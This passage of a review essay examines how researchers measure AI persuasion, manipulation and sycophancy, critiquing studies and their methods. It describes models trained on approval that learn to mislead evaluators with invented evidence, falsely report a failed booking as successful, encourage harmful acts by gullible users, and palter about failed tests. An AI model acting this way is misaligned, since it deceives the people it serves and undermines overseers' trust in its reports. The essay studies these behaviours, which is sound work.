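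Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some judged a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, and some chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other half they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

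The funds and supplements were fictitious, so the model couldn't make them better or worse. Any change in a participant's view had to come from what they read or heard. This design removes the model's effect on the world, but it doesn't separate informing people from manipulating them.

### Counting manipulative means

To make that separation, the researchers consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, then selected eight techniques of influence from earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues. The eight are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model searched the conversations about public policy for these techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when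 the researchers had asked Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal.

Some people started on the opposite side from the one that the cards or the model favoured. The next table shows how many of them changed sides, with percentages calculated from the researchers' published counts.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to use manipulative means |
|---|---|---|---|
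| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative means more than three times as often when told to, but the difference between 46% and 49% is not statistically significant. Most of its advantage over the cards must have come from something else, such as its arguments or the experience of a conversation. In the health study, telling the model to manipulate made a clear difference. But the researchers counted manipulative means only in the policy conversations, so the health result can't be traced to the use of those means.

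Some of the tactics may even have been counterproductive. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The causation could also run the other way, if a model appeals to guilt because someone is already resisting.

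The counts depend on how well the second model recognises manipulation. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but on a set of harder cases its labels matched people's only 57.3% of the time. Experts who looked at a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the model slightly more than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and with laypeople slightly less than chance (−0.046). These researchers published their agreement figures, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major papers on RLHF don't report how much their annotators agree.

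Better training for annotators might help, but the definitions are part of the difficulty. An appeal to fear counts as manipulative if it arouses "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger. Maligning an out-group includes blaming it "unfairly". Both definitions already contain a norm, so an annotator can't apply them without a view about how much fear the facts justify and who deserves the blame.

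The same conversation can be judged differently using another list. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A repair agent that mentions eight passed tests and leaves out two failed ones is paltering, but it uses none of the eight means on the Google DeepMind list. In the Google DeepMind study, both the model's arguments and the cards were allowed to be one-sided.

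*Machine Bullshit* reports that more than 80% of the responses tested received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering by 4.1%. These results don't show that the misleading language raised the ratings, since the same training may have improved the responses in other ways.

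### Persuasion without a correct answer

A simpler approach is to measure how much people's attitudes change without judging whether they should have changed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, AI systems or human persuaders argued for a position on British policy, and the researchers compared the resulting attitude change with that after a non-political chat. Randomly chosen online workers moved people by 4.7 points out of 100, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3 points, and AI systems by about 13.

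The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and several findings suggest that the amount of information matters. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. These limits also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8.

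Whether this is evidence that AI systems persuade by informing people depends on what counts as information. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's reports that they learned a lot therefore measure how informed they felt, not whether their beliefs became more accurate.

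Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Someone who values rational persuasion would probably accept the first kind of influence, at least when the claims are true, and object to the last. An experiment that varied accuracy while holding the number of claims fixed would help separate the effect of true information from that of false information, but not from the effect of judging a case by the number of claims.

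Fact-checking also tests claims one at a time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, as biased sampling of evidence. An AI system that mentioned only true facts in favour of a policy would pass every check. To detect the bias, an experimenter would need to know which facts a fair account would include, and people who disagree about a policy also disagree about that.

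How long a change of view lasts doesn't settle whether anyone was misled, because a false belief can last as long as a true one. A change that fades quickly may still suggest manipulation, since people tend to hold on to views longer if they have examined them carefully. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI systems had kept at least as large a share of their effect, which counts against the idea that they had merely overwhelmed people.

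In the fourth experiment, people talked with an AI system or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI system by 21.3 pence. There is no correct amount to give, and the researchers didn't classify any way of asking as illegitimate. The experiment clearly shows that the AI system was more influential, but it wasn't designed to test whether the system helped people act on their values or pressured them.

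### When the experimenter knows the answer

Experimenters don't need a list of forbidden means if they know something the evaluator doesn't, like someone who can test the repaired program while the reviewer reads only the report. Wen and colleagues had this advantage in their 2024 experiments, which used programs and questions about long passages. For each question, 35 experienced readers saw a model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The researchers compared the readers' decisions with an answer key.

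They also kept the quality of the work constant by looking only at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. If people accept more of these answers after training, better answers can't be the reason.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
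| Questions, with a reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

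It is much less certain that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that much of the result may come from "major bugs" that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but their criticism makes the percentages in the table weak evidence of how often standard training has this effect. The measurement method, which compares people's approval with a known answer, doesn't depend on how the model became misleading.

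This method also involves a modest value judgment. The answer key for the questions came from three to five people who had no time limit, so using it assumes that readers with unlimited time should be trusted over readers with limited time. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average. Few people would object to either standard, but under both, only correctness matters. A reader who preferred a well-argued wrong answer because it taught them something about the passage would count as mistaken.

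### Simulated evaluators

With known answers, researchers can also study training without human participants. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a model a label indicating how strict its simulated evaluator is. Under a strict label, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same flawed reward, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. It wrongly agreed more often under a permissive label. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points for wrongful agreement. The researchers could distinguish wrongful from justified agreement only because they had the correct answers.

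Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Some conversations were factual and others more personal. In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. The booking has failed whatever the assistant writes, so a good rating can't reward getting the ticket.

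Their other settings depend more on the researchers' judgment. In simulated therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or committing violence. Some approved when the assistant encouraged them, and it learned to do so. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers had decided beforehand which wishes an assistant shouldn't support. They had also made the users vulnerable by asking a language model to describe them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

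In another setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, users are unsure whether to try something like smoking, and those who try it have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. These later ratings imply that the assistant did well to encourage them. Williams and colleagues count this as manipulation because they classified the action as harmful from the start. Most people would agree with them about smoking, but this still involves choosing between earlier and later versions of a person, as in the case of Bob and Diana.

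Because the users were simulated, these results show that training can find and exploit bad feedback where it exists, but not how many real users would give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a very small fraction is enough. They also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler forms of manipulation. Forbidding specific means can therefore push an agent in training toward means that aren't forbidden.

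### Sycophancy and deserved agreement

Sycophancy has also been a problem in everyday products. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which tests 106 language models, cites documentation of the April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o over its sycophancy. The developer considered the behaviour bad enough to roll the model back, but the rollback wasn't a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much of the behaviour came from human feedback.

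Controlled studies suggest that people reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses as higher quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes earlier experiments in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased. Asking evaluators whether a model has unfairly swayed them is therefore unlikely to be a reliable test of whether it has.

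It is harder to show that the agreement was undeserved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* concludes that sycophantic models can make people's judgment worse, partly because people become less willing to act for the good of others. That concern is reasonable, but it depends on the researchers' own standard of good judgment. There is no answer key for who was in the right, and if someone has been treated badly by a friend, feeling less inclined to apologise might be an improvement.

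Other measures make the standard less visible. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 30 tasks, one measure has a language model rate responses from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), and the researchers treat anything above 5 as a sign of sycophancy. The scale is easy to apply, and the researchers could also use it on responses collected from ChatGPT itself, which connects the experiment to a product in use. But an honest response to an excellent idea should also score above 5. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticise the research for not examining how people perceive the responses. Those perceptions would be worth knowing, although people who like flattery may not see it as flattery.

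*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) regrades three collections of human preferences with a method that tries to account for whether the user's claim was valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This narrows the common explanation of sycophancy that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. The researchers conclude that the data can contain pressure to agree in some places, depending on the claim, the user, the subject and the instructions to annotators.

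Separating valid from invalid agreement is an improvement over counting all agreement as sycophancy. For a claim about arithmetic, the validity of agreement can be checked independently. For a plan to leave a marriage or a secure job, the grader needs some idea of when such a plan deserves support. The method then has the same difficulty as a list of forbidden means, because the result depends on the grader's norm for what counts as a valid claim.

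### Using the evaluator's own judgment as the standard

Researchers can avoid some of these judgments by comparing two ratings from the same evaluator. *RLHS* (2025) does this with shopping advice. Customers talk to a chatbot, decide whether to buy something, and rate their satisfaction. The study tests whether their satisfaction drops once they learn how the purchase turned out. A drop suggests that the first rating depended on a false impression, because the customer now knows what only the experimenter knew before. The study also tests whether training on feedback given with hindsight reduces the problem.

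Hindsight evaluation works well when the customer wants something definite, such as a television with a particular feature, and can later see whether they got it. It works less well if the chatbot also changes what the customer wants, because hindsight evaluation, like the final reward objective, uses the customer's later preferences as the standard.

Earlier preferences may not be a firm standard either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between pieces of unfamiliar text and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu did not need to know which text was better, only which one each person had chosen. The finding challenges the assumption in RLHF that a rating reflects a stable preference the rater had before being asked.

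Corrupted preferences can also go unnoticed later in training. Wu used a reward model to pick the best of several responses. When half of the preference data was corrupted, the model's picks were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it chose from more responses. A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the picks were improving.

The 91% figure may not apply to choices people care about. People may miss a swap because they didn't care much which text they chose, and they would probably notice if someone swapped their vote. But many evaluators are also asked to compare unfamiliar texts, so a designer who wants to protect an evaluator's original preference from an agent's influence may find that the evaluator hardly had one.
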